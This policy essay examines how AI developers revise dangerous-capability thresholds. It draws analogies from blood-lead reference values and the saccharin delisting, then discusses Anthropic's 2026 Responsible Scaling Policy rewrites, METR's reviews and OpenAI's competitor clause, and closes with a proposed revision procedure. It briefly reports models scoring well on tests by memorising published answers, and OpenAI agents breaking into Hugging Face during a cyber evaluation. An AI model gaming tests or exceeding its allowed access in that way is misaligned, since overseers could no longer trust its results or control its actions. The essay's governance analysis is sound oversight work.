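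In 2012 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) stopped using the term "level of concern" for blood lead because nobody had found a safe level. It adopted a reference value instead, the blood lead level that 97.5 per cent of American children aged one to five fall below. This value was 5 µg/dL in 2012 and 3.5 µg/dL in 2021. The 2021 cut therefore reflected lower exposure, not new evidence of harm. The CDC had planned to update the value every four years, but the first update took nine.

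A reference value of this kind identifies the one child in 40 with the highest exposure, regardless of how dangerous lead is. It has tightened only because exposure has fallen. AI capabilities are rising, so if a developer defined a threshold by comparison with other companies' models, the threshold would loosen as more capable models were released.

### Why saccharin came off the list

The National Toxicology Program listed saccharin as a likely carcinogen in 1981 because rats that ate large amounts developed bladder tumours. Researchers later found that high doses of sodium saccharin made solid particles form in the rats' urine. The particles injured the bladder lining, the cells multiplied to repair it, and tumours followed. Human urine has a different composition and doesn't form these particles in the same way.

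Other scientists could check this explanation's predictions. Mice and monkeys that ate saccharin did not develop the tumours, and studies of people who used it found no consistent increase in bladder cancer. The programme's outside advisers still voted narrowly against delisting saccharin in 1997, but the programme delisted it in 2000.

The case for removal was strong because it explained the alarming result. An AI developer could make a similar case if it showed that its models passed a dangerous-capability test because they had memorized published answers, and failed when researchers wrote new questions.

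### What each change justifies

A change in the evidence or the circumstances doesn't always justify moving the threshold. Often the developer should revise something else.

| What has changed | What the developer should revise | What it should leave alone |
|---|---|---|
| New evidence about how much capability causes harm | The threshold | |
| Models score near the maximum on a test | The test | The threshold, until a better test gives a reason to move it |
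| Safeguards have become stronger or weaker | The conditions for release | The finding about what the model can do |
| Rival models or other tools have improved | The estimate of total risk, and perhaps the response | The fixed baseline behind the finding |

The timing of reviews can also push thresholds up, even when every review is honest and correct. Suppose models become dangerous at a score of 100. Half of all developers have set their thresholds too low, at 80, and the other half too high, at 120. Each developer reviews its threshold only when one of its models reaches it, and then corrects it to 100. The first group's corrections will raise the average threshold from 100 to 110. The second group won't review its thresholds until its models score 120, by which time they are already dangerous.

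Reviews on fixed dates would catch both errors. They would also make it easier to recognise a revision that only removes an inconvenient limit, because a developer that found a real fault in a threshold would usually have reason to fix it before a model came close to reaching it.

### Anthropic's rewrite of February 2026

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) describes the original policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that keep the risk acceptable. The company dropped that unconditional promise in version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026.

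In its announcement, Anthropic said its thresholds had proved far more ambiguous than it expected. It called biology a "zone of ambiguity". Its models passed most of the quick tests, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the results didn't show that the risk was high. It had supported a long laboratory trial, but stronger models were available by the time such trials finished. Anthropic had added safeguards as a precaution, but found it hard to make a strong case for other companies or governments to act when it was uncertain about the risk itself.

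Anthropic also blamed a political climate that favoured competitiveness over regulation, and doubted that it could meet its own future requirements alone. It cited a RAND report that called security against the most capable states "currently not possible". The company could have defined the higher safeguards to be easy to meet, but thought this would defeat the purpose of the policy.

None of this was evidence that the models were safer than Anthropic had believed. If a company can't show that the risk is low, it has a reason to improve its tests and widen its safety margin. The argument for loosening the promise to pause was about feasibility and competition. Those are legitimate considerations, as they were when OSHA set its benzene limit at 1 ppm, but they don't change how dangerous a model is.

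Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) separates what the company plans to do regardless of what others do from what it recommends for the whole industry. The company now commits to delay only in certain situations involving a "highly capable" model, meaning one that crosses its threshold for automating AI research.

| Situation | Anthropic's commitment |
|---|---|
| It has or will soon have a highly capable model, with clear evidence that no competitor soon will | Delay as needed until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or no longer believes it has a significant lead |
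| It has strong evidence that all competitors with such models can make that argument | Match or exceed their protection, and delay until it can |
| A competitor has a much better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, without necessarily delaying |

Anthropic has not committed to delaying if several companies have such models and one of them can't show that it has contained the risk. A pause might matter most in that situation. In April the company added that it remained free to pause in other cases, and it now states that it would "strongly consider" doing so, but outsiders can't hold it to that.

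Anthropic offers more information in place of the old promise. It publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. Each report describes its models' abilities, how they might cause harm, what safeguards the company has and whether the benefits justify the remaining risk. Anthropic must obtain an outside review when a report covers a highly capable model and the redactions prevent readers from judging the conclusions. Reviewers must have no financial interest in the company, and they see a nearly complete version of the report.

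### The argument over the rewrite

Nathan Calvin, an AI policy advocate, accuses Anthropic of abandoning its unilateral commitments to slow down or stop. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, by the blogger thezvi, recounts how the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied by listing costly choices it had made, including strict biological filters and the delay of Mythos. The blogger agrees that they cost the company a good deal. These choices show that Anthropic sometimes accepts losses for safety, but no one can predict from them when it will do so again.

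An Anthropic employee, writing in a personal capacity in *responsible scaling policy v3*, responds that the policy never bound the company as tightly as people thought, because it had always allowed Anthropic to revise key commitments if other developers did not adopt similar ones. That is a fair answer to the charge of breaking a promise, but it also means the earlier thresholds gave less protection than many readers supposed.

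GovAI values the new reports for their transparency but notes that they still rely largely on the company's self-reporting. Later outside reviews have partly addressed this concern. In October 2026, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes disclosed in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted their review, but made no redactions and did not cause them to change any conclusion.

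A later review was harder for outsiders to use. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. In ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepts that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. He argues that publishing the details would show competitors how to go faster. He may be right, but without them readers have to trust METR instead of Anthropic.

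Anthropic has also changed who inside the company sees the full reports. Version 3.0 relied on wide circulation among staff as a check on excessive redaction. The July 2026 revision lets the company limit the unredacted version to as few as 200 employees, because it considers some of the material too sensitive to share with everyone. The revision also commits the company to disclosing every redaction in the public version. In April the company had strengthened another check by giving the Long-Term Benefit Trust the power to request outside reviews and approve the reviewers.

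### Rewording thresholds as models get close

Anthropic admitted in its April 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.7 that the wording of its higher biological threshold poorly matched the risk it was meant to cover, and rewrote the threshold the next month.

The old wording was too broad. Anthropic's planned safeguards at this level stayed the same, so the company did not avoid an expensive duty by rewriting the threshold. But it made the change after its models had arguably met the old definition.

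Anthropic has more often revised its threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. On 10 February 2026, two weeks before the rewrite, Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross this threshold, but conceded that ruling it out was becoming harder and required more subjective judgements than it would like. The table paraphrases three later versions of the threshold.

| Version | When Anthropic would consider the threshold met |
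|---|---|
| 3.0, February 2026 | A model could compress two years of 2018 to 2024 progress into one |
| 3.1, April 2026 | Models could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, *or* progress is twice as fast as it would be without much help from AI, plausibly because of AI, and could accelerate further |
| 3.4, July 2026 | As in April, but progress must also be twice the fastest rate sustained without much help from AI, and further acceleration must be likely |

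"Twice as fast" means two years' progress in one year. If effective compute normally grows ninefold in a year, it grows 81-fold in a year at double speed.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (April 2026) mainly clarified whether the company meant faster progress or more productive researchers. The July change made the threshold harder to meet by comparing progress with its earlier rate instead of the rate expected without AI. Suppose progress once ran at 1 unit a year, would now have slowed to 0.6 without AI, and actually runs at 1.2. That is double the rate expected without AI, so it could meet the April definition, but it is only 1.2 times the earlier rate, so it can't meet the July one.

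Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) gives a reason for changing the April wording. The company wants to detect self-reinforcing AI progress, and progress will not run away if other causes keep slowing it as much as AI speeds it up. This argument holds as long as those causes persist. If they stopped, the acceleration would appear quickly, and the company would have had less warning than under the April wording.

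The new wording took effect on 8 July, a week before the assessment date for the models in Anthropic's next Risk Report. In that report, the company concluded that progress had accelerated by less than a factor of two. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from those models was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from the private report's figures, according to Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026), although most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking the threshold had not been crossed.

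METR later estimated that progress since October 2025 was 1.9 times the earlier rate, with an interval from 1.5 to 2.8 (The Indian Express, *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*). Because the interval includes two, the data couldn't establish whether Anthropic had crossed the twofold threshold. Ajeya Cotra, a METR researcher who did not work on the report, concluded from the same evidence that it had, which she gave as a personal opinion in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026).

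Four days later, on 10 November, Anthropic announced in a stock-market filing that it had met the threshold. Zinner reports that the company based this on the models it expects to build and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed in current models. So the July rewording had not prevented the company from reaching an unwelcome finding. Taking expected progress into account is also sensible, because the research behind an acceleration is already finished by the time it shows up in benchmark scores. But Anthropic has not published the forecasts, so outsiders can't check them.

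Anthropic has said it is still "evaluating the implications" of having met the threshold. A week earlier, according to UA.News' *Anthropic may soon reach the AI self-improvement threshold*, it was also considering revising the policy again to preserve human control over the development of frontier models. Such a revision would be easier to judge if Anthropic had decided the consequences of crossing the threshold before crossing it.

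### How OpenAI can adjust its requirements

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework also allows the company to adjust its safeguard requirements if another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the real-world risks had changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, and judge that it would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also have to keep its safeguards more protective than the competitor's. Anterola and colleagues cite this clause as a way OpenAI's assessment of risk depends on what others do.

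These conditions are more specific than a general right to revise, and the public acknowledgement matters most, because a quiet change would be hard to detect. But the last condition would still let OpenAI weaken its safeguards a great deal. If OpenAI's filters stopped 99 per cent of dangerous requests and a competitor's stopped half, OpenAI could let its own fall to 60 per cent and still be more protective than the competitor.

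The competitor might also repair its filters a month later. OpenAI's relaxed model would then be easier to misuse than the competitor's, and the reason for relaxing it would be gone. Any such adjustment should therefore expire after a fixed period unless OpenAI shows again that the conditions hold. Anthropic's commitments also depend on competitors, but one of them is meant to strengthen safeguards rather than relax them, because Anthropic promises to try to match better safeguards elsewhere.

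OpenAI is rewriting a framework that it wrote before July 2026, when its agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cyber evaluation. An incident is a much better reason to revise a threshold than a competitor's release, because it can reveal a danger that the tests and safeguards missed. OpenAI does not appear to have published a replacement, so it is unclear whether it will keep the clause about competitors.

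### A procedure for revising thresholds

A developer could adopt the following rules before its next model comes near a threshold.

1. **Set the review dates in advance.** Every six months would fit the schedule of Anthropic's Risk Reports, and the developer should examine every threshold, including those that no model has approached. It should keep the date even when nothing seems to have changed. The CDC's missed updates left some children with raised blood lead below the reference value for years longer than planned.

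2. **State what will trigger an earlier review.** Suitable triggers include a serious incident, a test on which models score near the maximum, a large trial with a surprising result, and a failure of safeguards. The developer should also state which part of the policy each trigger can change. A saturated test, for example, would require a new test within a fixed time, with precautionary safeguards until it was ready.

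3. **Require equally good evidence for raising and lowering a threshold.** A study that supports a higher threshold should meet the same standards of size, preregistration and independence as one that supports a lower threshold. The developer can still weigh the costs of the two possible errors when it decides. It should also count every review it commissions. If each has a 5 per cent chance of wrongly clearing a dangerous model, five independent reviews have a 23 per cent chance of producing at least one such result.

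4. **Publish the reasons and both results.** The developer should show the old wording beside the new, explain what it has learned since the last decision and, for one round of tests, report whether each model crosses the threshold under both versions. Had Anthropic done this in July, readers could have seen whether the extra condition changed the outcome. The company already keeps something similar for its safety goals. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) preserves the original wording and target date of each goal that it has completed or substantially changed.

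5. **Have an outsider check the change before it takes effect.** The reviewer should see the unredacted evidence, including any forecasts, and publish a view on whether it supports the change. The developer shouldn't be able to veto that view. If a danger is urgent, the developer should tighten the threshold at once and let the review follow. A looser threshold should wait for the review, and a model that has already reached the old threshold should keep its safeguards in the meantime.
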